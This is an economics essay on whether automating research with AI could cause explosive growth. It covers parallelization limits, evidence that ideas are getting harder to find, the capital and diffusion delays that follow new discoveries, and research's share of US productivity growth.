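A factory owner who doubles the staff, machines and buildings can at least make twice as many of the same product, but doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee twice the useful output. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results.

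Some parts of research also have to wait for others. Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, before the factory ran much better.

Good estimates of λ are scarce. Some of the best evidence comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked US patents to the firms that own them. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 39 percent more. These figures describe single firms and don't prove that the spending caused the patents. For the whole economy, λ could be lower still, because rival firms duplicate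 each other's work more than one firm duplicates its own.

Forecasts of automated research apply such relationships far outside the range of the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that TFP would rise about 50-fold if AI research effort grew fivefold every year for a decade. At the usual pace, that rise would take more than 300 years. Ten years of fivefold growth would multiply research effort almost ten-million-fold, while American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. According to a footnote in the paper, AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, in which case λ would fall as their numbers grew.

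Trammell's objection goes further than a falling λ. Standard growth models allow each extra researcher to add less than the last, but they still let technology advance as fast as anyone likes, provided there are enough researchers. In those models, some number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell thinks this is implausible and adds a second quantity, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research input is then the smaller of two numbers:

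effective research input = min(R, P)

R is the research effort available and P is the most that researchers can use productively at one time. A simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once would raise P, as would better software for coordinating AI agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams.

When the software loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the outcome depends on how fast P grows. The table continues the earlier example, in which λ is 1, β is 0.8 and software progress speeds up by itself. It assumes that P already limits research at the start.

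| Rise in P for each 1% gain in software efficiency | Speed of progress after ten doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 4 times the starting speed |
| 0.9% | 2 times |
| 0.8% | Unchanged |
| 0.6% | A quarter |

The first three rows are the three cases Trammell describes. If P keeps up with research effort, his model gives the same result as the standard one. If P grows a little more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If P grows just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. If P grows more slowly still, progress fades.

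AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training for each one, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in P. But the copies also share the model's biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers may eventually be able to train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. They can also make each AI researcher smarter without adding more of them.

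Coordination would not remove the steps that must happen in order. Some of the calculations in training an AI model need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. In a battery laboratory, P also depends on the number of benches and technicians, so better coordination software would raise it much less.

Trammell concludes only that these limits might delay or prevent a software explosion. He thinks the size of P has barely been studied. To estimate it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model in METR's test. The number of agents at which progress levelled off would be an estimate of P. The improvements volunteers have already made to NanoGPT could also help estimate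 it. If most of these improvements work independently of each other, many people could have found them at the same time, but if each builds on the one before, extra researchers would have had to wait.

### The evidence that research gets harder

The standard evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as the growth rate of something useful, like TFP or crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, research productivity would stay the same.

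Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers in the whole US economy from investment in intellectual property, a national accounts category that is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divide this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. TFP growth fell by a little less than half over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. At that rate of decline, the country would have to double its research effort about every 14 years to keep growth constant.

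The measure is crude. For example, American firms use ideas from abroad, and TFP can change because workers move between firms. But the errors would have to be enormous to account for a 41-fold fall.

Bloom and colleagues also find that research productivity has fallen for individual products. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity for chips has fallen by 6.8 percent a year. It has fallen by about 5 percent a year for seed yields, and the decline is similar for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 percent of a sample of firms, though Bloom and colleagues consider these data weaker.

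### Where the values of β come from

These rates of decline give the values of β in the growth formulas. If λ is 1, research productivity falls by β percent for each 1 percent rise in technology, so

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

For chips, this ratio is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.1, with research productivity falling 5.1 percent a year and TFP growing about 1.6 percent. Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy, but chips have also improved far faster. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so steeply for chips because the number of chip researchers rose so sharply.

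The result depends on how researchers measure progress. Transistor density is only a stand-in for computing per dollar, which is what matters to AI. If computing per dollar had grown half as fast as density, the same research record would imply a β of 0.4, and AI would have to do much more of the research to set off explosive growth.

The software value of about 1 is the least secure. It rests on estimates that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, as an alternative estimate has it, the same growth in effort would give a β of about 0.5, and the software loop would sustain itself if thinking were the only input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same condition, that λ must exceed β, but calls the underlying model highly simplistic. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation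 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues more confidently that the evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The software data cover years in which companies were also buying far more chips for experiments, so the added computing power may explain part of what looks like a low β.

### What patents show

Fort and colleagues doubt that falling research productivity means ideas are harder to find. Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of finding ideas from research spending and growth. They attribute the widening gap between the two to β, so any other drag on growth would look like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues also object that Bloom's method can fit any data, because each industry or period can have its own β.

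They therefore examine the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. Their data cover American private businesses from 1977 to 2021, including the small and unlisted firms that many earlier studies left out. Research spending in these data roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed relatively flat, which matches the pattern Bloom and colleagues found.

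But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose overall. They fell among listed companies, and such declines had motivated the early theories of diminishing returns. Even at those companies, though, citations from other firms and breakthrough patents both increased per dollar. Firms' patenting also became more responsive to research spending, with the associated increase in patents rising from 20 to 39 percent.

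Fort and colleagues then tested whether the average firm had come to produce fewer patents from the same amount of research. They ran 18 versions of the test and found a significant long-term decline in only two. They also compared the growth in each firm's stock of patents with the growth in its sales per worker. The link was positive in most periods and, if anything, strongest in the later years. Growth in sales per worker that was unrelated to a firm's own patents did weaken.

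This is strong evidence that firms have not become worse at producing patents. It is much weaker evidence against a high β, because each new patent adds a smaller percentage to a firm's stock of patents as that stock grows. A firm that keeps getting the same number of patents per dollar will see its stock grow more and more slowly unless it spends more. In Romer's model, where β is zero, patents per dollar would have to rise in proportion to all the ideas discovered so far.

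The link between patents and growth can be steady but weak. If each research dollar always yielded the same number of patents, and a 1 percent larger stock of patents always raised productivity by a third of a percent, all four of Fort and colleagues' tests would show no deterioration. Yet β for productivity would be 3, close to Bloom's 3.1. Fort and colleagues' results are consistent with something like this, since the growth that firms' patents predict stayed fairly constant while research spending tripled.

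Patents also miss trade secrets and much software and know-how. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these unpatented ideas could be getting harder to find even if patentable ones are not.

They do show that something besides ideas is slowing growth, which should lower the estimate of β a little. If the whole slowdown in TFP growth since the 1930s had other causes, research productivity would have fallen only 23-fold, in line with the rise in research effort, and β would be about 2.6. A tenfold increase in research input would then eventually multiply the level of technology by 2.4, compared with 2.1 at Bloom's value.

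Other drags on growth could matter more for automated research than this small correction suggests. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where one of Fort's co-authors works, lists slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, a slower-growing workforce, and regulation that protects established companies. Some of these would subtract from growth whatever AI discovered. But if ideas spread less easily than they used to, each AI discovery would also raise output less, because fewer firms would use it. AI might help lagging firms catch up by explaining new methods to them, but it could not change the regulations that protect their established competitors.

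### Whether effort moves to new products

Another objection to Bloom and colleagues is that research may get harder for each product without getting harder overall. For example, engineers improved steam engines until further gains became difficult, then moved on to electric motors. Bloom and colleagues answer that if growth came entirely from inventing new products, research productivity for the whole economy should have stayed constant, but it fell 41-fold.

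Supporters of the challenge have an explanation for the fall in the aggregate figure. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell describes a family of models in which the number of products grows with the population, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and each product improves at a steady rate. Additional researchers develop new products because a monopoly on a new product pays for the research. Growth therefore doesn't speed up when the number of researchers rises, even though inventing has not become harder.

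Bloom's case studies were meant to test this, since they measure research on a single product or field at a time. But according to Trammell, Philippe Aghion and co-authors argued in a 2025 reply that the test fails, because when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs replace it with one that still has room for improvement. Studies that follow chips or corn for decades would then show falling research productivity even while research in the economy as a whole kept moving to easier problems.

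Almeida and colleagues describe two statistical studies that support the challengers. Ang and Madsen analyzed 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, and their estimates imply a β of only about 0.02. They concluded that a wider range of products had cancelled out the effect of additional research. Klüppel and Knott estimate a β slightly below zero, which would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier. They speculate that research productivity fell for other reasons, such as worsening research practices inside firms and too much research relative to development.

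Trammell guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the decline in research productivity. He also found a serious flaw in most models of the second family. In them, research spread over fewer products improves each one faster, and enough of an old product can make up for the lack of new ones. These models therefore imply that an economy could produce an infinite amount in an arbitrarily short time by rapidly shrinking its range of products. Any country, company or charity could have tried this, but none seems to have come close to achieving it.

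He sees two ways to avoid this flaw. One is a limit on how fast anyone can improve a given product. In the first such model, which the economist Alwyn Young published in 1998, extra researchers add very little to the improvement of a single product. Once there are enough researchers to produce anything new, the rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then add as much to the rate as going from a million to a trillion.

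In the extreme case, no number of researchers could make a product's efficiency grow faster than some fixed rate. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, just as engineers can't transform a factory in minutes. If machines could also do all the production, output would still accelerate, because robots could build more robots and would get better at it. Its growth rate would rise exponentially, but output would not become infinite by a particular date.

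Without robots, a limit like g on how fast existing products can improve is much more restrictive. Counting the extra capital that better technology pays for, output per worker would grow at about 1.5 times g. With g at 5 percent a year, automated research could raise output growth to about 7.5 percent, not counting any gains from a wider choice of products. Beyond that point, more AI researchers could not make any existing product improve faster.

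The other possibility is that the world has wasted most of its research on needless variety. Entrepreneurs may keep reinventing slightly different versions of the same thing because each needs their own patent or trade secret. AI researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid this could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers generations ago and couldn't build anything. This would be the best possible result for research without robots, but Trammell considers it much less plausible than a limit on speed.

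### Whether AI would make ideas easier to find

All estimates of β come from research that people did, and AI might change how quickly research gets harder. One reason for optimism is that new ideas often combine old ones, so the number of possible ideas grows faster than the number of known ones. With 1,000 known ingredients there are about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible sets of three. One more ingredient adds 499,500 sets of three. In a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, people's capacity to examine such combinations limits growth long before the combinations run out.

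AI could help researchers choose which ideas to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) treats the choice of a hypothesis as a prediction about which of a vast number of combinations is most likely to work. Scientists rely on theory and intuition to make this prediction, while a model trained on past results can score millions of candidates so that laboratories can test the highest-scoring ones first.

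In their 2026 review, Agrawal and colleagues calculate scientific productivity by multiplying the productivity of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing the designs. If AI tripled the productivity of idea generation but the extra ideas made testing a third less productive, the whole process would be only twice as productive.

Whether such a gain would last depends on β. Agrawal and colleagues use a version of Romer's equation, in which a permanent rise in scientific productivity permanently raises growth. They would consider a rise in growth from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational. In their equation, that takes a doubling of scientific productivity. With β at 3.1, the same doubling would raise growth only temporarily and eventually leave technology 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A better way of searching makes the next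 discovery easier, but later discoveries can still become harder to find.

AI would have to remove a cause of the rising difficulty to lower β. One possible cause is the growing amount that people must learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. AI systems can absorb the literature of several fields at once, and each copy has the same knowledge without having to study. Another possible cause is that firms have to take less talented researchers as they hire more of them. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that this explains some of the measured decline in research productivity and is temporary. Copies of an AI researcher would all be equally able, so adding more would not lower their average ability.

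Nobody knows how much of β these causes explain. If they explained half, β would fall from 3.1 to about 1.55, and a tenfold rise in research input would leave technology 4.4 times higher instead of 2.1 times. With λ at 1, the loop in which output pays for automated research would have about 97 percent of the strength that explosive growth needs, up from about 50 percent. Research would still get harder as technology advances, though, and laboratory work would still be in short supply.

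AI could also make research harder by narrowing what people study. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model innovation as a process in which AI condenses existing knowledge and a human researcher then combines what is left into something new. The researcher has nothing to combine if too little material is left, and is overwhelmed if there is too much. AI relieves the overload, but it may also filter out facts that would later have proved valuable. In the range between these extremes, which Mi and colleagues call an AI trap, faster progress in AI lowers research productivity. Faster AI still raises long-run growth in their model, though the economy may need more people in research to achieve it.

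Their result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that only people can have new ideas. If AI could recombine knowledge itself, people's limited capacity to absorb it would matter less. But AI could also narrow the search, as the language model in the catalyst study did when it tried a smaller range of recipes than the chemists. If millions of copies of one model chose the same lines of research, the crowding would lower λ and could leave better ideas unexplored. Companies could reduce this risk by using several models or by setting aside part of their budget for unlikely candidates.

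More capable AI researchers alone don't overcome a high β either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in capability, which let AI do more of the research, with gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more researchers. If capability improves while the number of AI researchers stays fixed, growth can't remain exponential, just as it can't with a fixed number of human researchers. If efficiency improves but capability lags, the tasks only people can do become the bottleneck, as physical tasks would without robots.

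### Rising difficulty and hard limits

A high β makes progress require more research but never ends it. At a β of 3.1, each doubling of technology takes 8.6 times as much research as the last, but with enough researchers the tenth doubling still happens. A speed limit such as Trammell's g sets a minimum time for each doubling. If technology has a hard ceiling, doublings beyond it are impossible.

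The table compares them for an economy whose technology was improving by 1 percent a year when research input suddenly rose a thousandfold and stayed there. λ is 1 and β is 3.1 throughout.

| Technology compared with the start | Rising difficulty only | With a speed limit of 10% a year | With a ceiling at 5 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 7 years | 3 months |
| 4 times | 2.3 years | 14 years | 2.3 years |
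| 8 times | 20 years | 32 years | Never |

Trammell objects that standard models allow a whole economy's technology to double in three months, which is hard to believe. The speed limit matters most at the beginning, when research is still easy. Once technology reaches about 4.4 times its starting level, the rising difficulty of research is the tighter constraint and the speed limit no longer binds.

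The table's first and last columns are identical until technology reaches the ceiling. In reality, progress would probably slow as technology neared the ceiling, but well below it the two cases would look much the same. A century of steady growth therefore can't show whether a ceiling exists or how far away it is.

Physics limits how much research can improve some technologies. A silicon solar cell can't turn more than about 29 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27 percent, so AI researchers could add at most a couple of points. They could also try stacking a second material on the silicon to capture a different part of the light, which would raise the limit. Many limits apply to only one way of meeting a need, so a different product can avoid them. Others, like the thermodynamic limit on heat engines, apply to every design of that kind.

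Limits on productivity in some fields would hold back the whole economy if those fields' products were hard to replace. Suppose half of all fields could never more than double their productivity, while the other half became infinitely productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two halves, total output could rise at most fourfold, or eightfold if every worker moved into the fields that still needed people. At 1 percent growth a year, an eightfold rise would take about 200 years, so human researchers might never have noticed such a limit. Automated research could reach it within decades.

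## New ideas and the physical capital they need

A discovery adds nothing to output until somebody uses it. An airline can start using better software for assigning planes to routes within days, with the planes and airports it already has. But it can't benefit from a better jet engine until a factory has built the engine and, often, a new aircraft to carry it. Economists call progress like the engine embodied technical change, because it raises output only once firms have built and installed equipment that contains it. They call progress like the software disembodied technical change.

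The jet engine example comes from Robert Solow, the MIT economist whose 1957 paper set the standard way of measuring technical progress. In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, Solow (2001) recalls thinking that the 1957 paper might have badly understated the importance of investment. In a model he published in 1960, new technology affects output only once somebody buys the equipment that contains it.

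Many ideas fall between these extremes. Solow had heard that chemical engineers design much of their technology so that companies can add it cheaply to existing plants. Similarly, a battery maker might be able to use a better liquid electrolyte on its existing production line, but switching to a solid electrolyte could require a new factory.

### How much past growth came through new equipment

Solow's model was plausible, but for decades economists found almost no evidence of embodiment in the data. One reason, according to Solow, is that the average age of equipment barely changes when an economy grows steadily, so embodied and disembodied progress look the same. In 1964 the economist Edward Denison dismissed the question as unimportant for American policy, arguing that making the average machine a year newer would hardly raise output.

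Denison's argument holds only while machines improve slowly. In *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001), equipment improves by 4 percent a year and earns 17 percent of income. With those values, making the average machine a year newer raises output by about 0.7 percent. If automated research made equipment improve by 30 percent a year, the same change would raise output by about 4.6 percent.

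Economists eventually measured embodied progress through prices. If equipment of a given quality gets cheaper each year relative to consumer goods, the technology for making equipment is improving faster than the technology for making consumer goods. Computers are the extreme case, since processing power that cost $373,933 in 1970 cost about $6 by the late 1990s.

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell's *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997) attributes about 60 percent of postwar American growth to better and cheaper equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63 percent to equipment and 35 percent to disembodied progress, which doesn't depend on new capital. The Cleveland Fed's *How Much of Economic Growth Is Fueled by Investment-Specific Technological Progress* (1999) attributes 37 percent to equipment, 15 percent to buildings and the other 48 percent to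 disembodied progress. Its estimate for buildings relies on data from 200 office buildings, where rents fell by about 1.5 percent for each year of a building's age.

Moura (2020), in *Total factor productivity and the measurement of neutral technology*, finds that disembodied progress explained more than 85 percent of American growth before 1973 but less than 25 percent afterwards, a change these averages don't show. Moura also shows that standard TFP figures mix the two kinds of progress, so the A in the idea production function already includes some progress that depended on new equipment.

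If AI's discoveries resembled those of the past 50 years, most of their benefit would depend on investment. But some of this investment can happen quickly. Cummins and Violante, in *Investment-specific technical change in the United States (1947-2000)*, count software, which a firm can copy in seconds, as equipment. They find that the quality of equipment and software improved by 4 percent a year after the war and by more than 6 percent a year in the 1990s. Solow warns that such estimates depend on assumptions about how firms set prices.

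### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

If firms replace 8 percent of their equipment each year and a discovery works only in new machines, 34 percent of machines (1 − 0.92⁵) contain it after five years. The discovery reaches half the machines after a little over eight years and 90 percent after almost 28. Greenwood and Jovanovic use a faster rate of wear for equipment, 12.4 percent a year, at which 48 percent of the stock is new after five years, though buildings last much longer.

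This delay would flatten the burst of growth from a sudden rise in research. In the earlier example, AI multiplied research input by ten overnight and TFP growth jumped from 1 to 10 percent a year. The table compares that case with one where every discovery needs new equipment and firms replace 8 percent of their equipment each year. In the second case, the level of technology in use is the average across all machines, old and new.

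| Years after the jump | Growth if ideas work at once | Growth if ideas need new equipment | Technology in use compared with the old path, at once | Technology in use compared with the old path, new equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

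With the delay, growth never gets much above 3.2 percent, although technology ends up 2.1 times higher in both cases. Actual growth would fall somewhere between the two cases, since some ideas take effect immediately.

Firms could also scrap old machines early. Greenwood and Jovanovic explain that they often wait because the new machine costs money and the old one is already paid for. Suppose a new oven would cost a bakery $7,000 a year in interest and wear. The baker would keep her old oven until it broke if the new one saved $5,000 a year in labour and fuel, but she would replace it immediately if the saving were $10,000. Very large improvements should therefore spread faster than small ones, as long as oven makers can fill the orders.

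### Building more capital

An idea that works at once still takes years to have its full effect, because firms have to build the extra machines it pays for. Suppose output follows

Y = A · K^0.35 · L^0.65

where K is capital, L is labour and 0.35 is capital's share of income. If TFP (A) doubles, output doubles immediately. In the long run capital grows in proportion to output, which makes both proportional to A^(1/0.65). Output therefore ends up 2^(1/0.65), or about 2.9, times its original level.

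The time this takes depends on how fast capital builds up. Suppose the economy always invests 20 percent of its output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 8 percent of it wears out each year. Before the discovery, investment exactly covers the wear. Afterwards investment doubles to 16 percent of the capital stock, so capital starts growing by 8 percent a year. If K stands for capital relative to its starting level, then

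dK/dt = 0.08 · (2 · K^0.35 − K)

and the solution is K^0.65 = 2 − e^(−0.052t), where 0.052 is 0.65 × 0.08.

| Years after TFP doubles | Capital compared with the start | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 40 | 2.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Long run | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |

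Output is halfway through its rise from 2.0 to 2.9 when it reaches about 2.45. At that point K^0.65 is 1.46, so e^(−0.052t) is 0.54 and t is about 12 years. A lower wear rate of 5 percent a year is more realistic once buildings count. At that rate, if investment again just covered the wear at the start, output would take 19 years to get halfway.

This calculation assumes that the discovery also doubles the productivity of the people who make capital goods, including construction crews. The 2.9 is 2 × 1.45, and the 1.45 comes entirely from making machines and buildings with half the resources. If the discovery helped every industry except the ones that make capital goods, those goods would become twice as expensive relative to everything else. The same share of spending would then buy no more of them than before, and output would only double.

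### What sets the pace of building

Construction labour is probably the tightest limit without robots. In the example, capital goods make up a fifth of output, so roughly a fifth of the workforce makes them, directly or through suppliers. Doubling construction without making those workers more productive would require another fifth of the workforce. AI might free that many people from desk jobs, but they would need training, and an electrician's apprenticeship typically lasts several years.

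Extra labour can speed up only part of the permit process. AI could draft the application for a battery factory overnight and help officials read it, but if the rules require a wildlife survey through all four seasons, the survey still takes a year. Governments could change such rules, just as regulators moved faster for COVID vaccines, but people may object more to a new factory near their homes than patients did to a vaccine.

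Building a factory takes steel, cement, copper and electrical equipment, and if suppliers are already running at full capacity, they have to expand before their customers can. Some construction steps also have to happen in order. For example, builders can't put up walls until the foundations have hardened.

Saving is less of a limit on building new capital than it might seem, because a discovery that raises TFP also raises the output available to invest. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum post by an engineer who builds AI systems, reports that South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its fastest. In the example economy, matching that rate before the discovery would take 53 percent of output. Once TFP had doubled, capital would be worth only 1.25 years of output, and matching the rate would take 27 percent.

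At 13.2 percent a year, capital would reach 2.9 times its starting level in under nine years. The post also says that China's electricity production grew by about 14.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. It gives no source for either figure. Both countries also had advantages that a world at the frontier of technology would lack. They could buy machines that richer countries had already developed, and millions of their workers were leaving farms for factories and building sites.

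### How long new technologies take to spread

New technologies have spread much more slowly than the replacement of old equipment alone would imply. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite a study in which 265 innovations took an average of 41 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual use. In a smaller set of 21 products, output took about 15 years to cover the same range.

Steam locomotives took 54 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption on American railways, while diesels took only 12. Greenwood and Jovanovic call the diesel a smaller innovation, and it could also run on existing tracks. Even so, diesels did not make up half of all locomotives until about 25 years after the first one appeared.

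Old capital explains some of these delays. American factories were slow to adopt electricity in the early 1900s partly because their water- and steam-powered plants still worked. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, which were building new plants anyway, adopted it first. If automated research made the economy grow faster, firms would build more new plants, which should speed up adoption.

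People also have to learn to use new equipment. The Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856, but its output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year, or 58 percent in total. A study of 2,000 firms found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15 percent over its first 14 years.

Learning can make growth look worse for a while. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which better information technology raised the rate of improvement in new equipment from 3.5 to 5 percent a year. Productivity fell below its old trend and took about 30 years to overtake it, or about 20 if firms didn't need to learn. The result depends on how slowly they assumed firms learn and adopt new technology, so it shows that a long dip is possible but doesn't show that AI would cause one.

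AI could shorten some of these delays. It could identify which new machines suit a small manufacturer's factory and teach the staff to run them, although the trial with laboratory beginners suggests that instructions alone improve manual skills only a little. But AI couldn't pay off the old machines or expand the factories that make new ones.

Greenwood and Jovanovic say that technologies spread faster now than a century ago. The Economic Innovation Group describes a slower spread of ideas from leading firms. These can both be true, since buying a new machine is easier than copying how the best firm uses it.

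Greenwood and Jovanovic also cite an estimate that putting technologies to use costs the United States about 20 times as much as research does, since every user has to pay for equipment and training. If AI made research free and nothing else changed, the total cost of new technology would fall by only about 5 percent. Most of the gain would have to come from more and better ideas.

### Aiming research at the delay

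Researchers could look for ideas that need little capital, such as better schedules, software and ways of running existing plants. These ideas are the fastest route to growth without more physical labour, because nobody has to build anything. Moura estimates that disembodied technology improved by about 2 percent a year before 1973. If automated research restored that rate, it would add almost 2 percentage points to annual growth before anything new was built.

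But since 1973 the rate has been only 0.04 to 0.2 percent a year, even though firms have greatly increased their research spending. Perhaps the easy improvements of this kind have run out, or perhaps firms have put so much effort into learning to use new equipment that the gains don't show up in the statistics. AI would be more likely to reverse the decline if the cause were a shortage of people looking for improvements, as it may be in restaurants and small workshops, most of which have never been able to afford an operations analyst.

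Research could also make building cheaper and faster. AI could design parts that crews bolt together on site, plan deliveries so that nobody stands idle, and catch mistakes in drawings before anyone pours concrete. Better design can also save material. Chicago's Sears Tower, completed in 1974, is 200 feet taller than the Empire State Building, completed in about 1931, but weighs almost 40 percent less.

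If such research doubled what each worker in capital goods could produce, output would eventually rise by 45 percent without additional workers. If it doubled productivity only in making equipment, the gain would be 18 percent, based on Greenwood and Jovanovic's figures. Doubling productivity would be harder for buildings, since their technology improved by only 1 percent a year, compared with 3.2 percent for equipment, according to estimates in the Cleveland Fed article. At 1 percent a year, productivity takes 70 years to double.

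The engineer's post argues that much of the capital that matters is small and valuable, so its cost comes mostly from design and skilled work rather than the amount of material. As people get richer, they spend more on things like chips and medical devices because they don't need many houses each. A hospital MRI scanner often costs more than $1 million, partly because manufacturers make few of them, so each one has to cover a large share of the cost of skilled labour and specialized equipment. The engineer got this cost breakdown from OpenAI's model o3 and doesn't trust its precise figures.

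Suppose design, engineering and coordination made up 60 percent of a scanner's cost and AI did all of that work for free. The same money would then buy 2.5 scanners instead of one, but technicians would have to assemble 2.5 times as many, and hospitals would need rooms and staff for them. The gain would still be large for high-value goods that take little assembly. Chips fit this argument less well than their size suggests, because increasing output soon requires new factories, which are among the most complicated buildings in the world.

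Higher returns would also attract more investment. In the example economy, doubling TFP raises the return on capital after depreciation from 6 to 20 percent a year. If investment then rose from 20 to 30 percent of output, half of the remaining rise would take 5 years instead of 12. Even with the higher investment, households would consume 75 percent more than before TFP doubled.

The economy would then be building three times as much each year as before the discovery. If TFP had also doubled in construction and equipment making, this would take 50 percent more workers in those industries. If it hadn't, the extra investment would have to come entirely from moving workers into those industries, and reaching the same point would take almost 50 years. Moving workers can speed up building only until other jobs that need people run short of them. Trammell and Korinek note that, as long as research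 keeps getting harder at the usual rate, even fully automated research would eventually need a growing number of workers to make its chips.

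## How much of economic growth comes from research

The growth formulas so far assume that all TFP growth comes from research. If only part of it does, faster research would add less to growth than they imply. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this for Epoch AI in 2025, estimating that research explains about 20 percent of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They concluded that AI would do more for growth by automating ordinary work than by automating research.

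### Where the 20 percent comes from

American TFP grew 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits 0.2 percentage points of that to research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms. Erdil and Barnett added 0.2 points for public research, based on an estimate that it accounts for a quarter of TFP growth. The total, 0.4 points, is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of the 1.9 percent yearly growth in labour productivity. They attribute the rest of TFP growth to things like better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how.

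The private figures match an earlier table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and newer data change little. In the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year and TFP by 0.9 percent from 1987 to 2024, and private research still contributed 0.2 percentage points.

The figure for public research comes from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which tracked productivity for 15 years after each significant postwar change in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. More money for civilian research clearly raised TFP, but only after 8 to 15 years. The results for military research were too imprecise to use, so Fieldhouse and Mertens counted its contribution as zero. Their first version attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to public research, as ITIF (2023),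 a Washington think tank, reported. The December 2025 revision lowered that to a fifth. By the revised estimate, public research has added 0.19 points a year since 1990, so Erdil and Barnett's total still holds.

Their total leaves out the direct returns to the firms that own the research, because the bureau's 0.2 points covers only the benefits that spill over to other firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the full effect includes both. The productivity tables list the direct returns under capital, at 0.1 points a year. Adding them brings research's contribution to 0.5 points, or a quarter of labour productivity growth. Because the bureau rounds to the nearest tenth, the true share could be from 20 to 30 percent.

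Sveikauskas (2007), an economist at the bureau, argued in *R&D and Productivity Growth* that adding the contributions of public and private research counts some ideas twice and makes the total too high, since a company usually has to do a lot of its own research to turn a government laboratory's insight into a drug. He also put the returns to many kinds of public research near zero. Fieldhouse and Mertens have newer evidence covering the whole economy, and their estimate barely changes when they assume that private research matters up to three times as much. Double counting is therefore probably a small problem.

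### Who gets the credit for new machines

Capital deepening makes up almost half of labour productivity growth in these accounts, but firms buy many of their machines because technology has improved. Sveikauskas notes that growth accounting records only the immediate source of growth. If a discovery makes a new machine worth buying, the gain from installing it counts as capital deepening.

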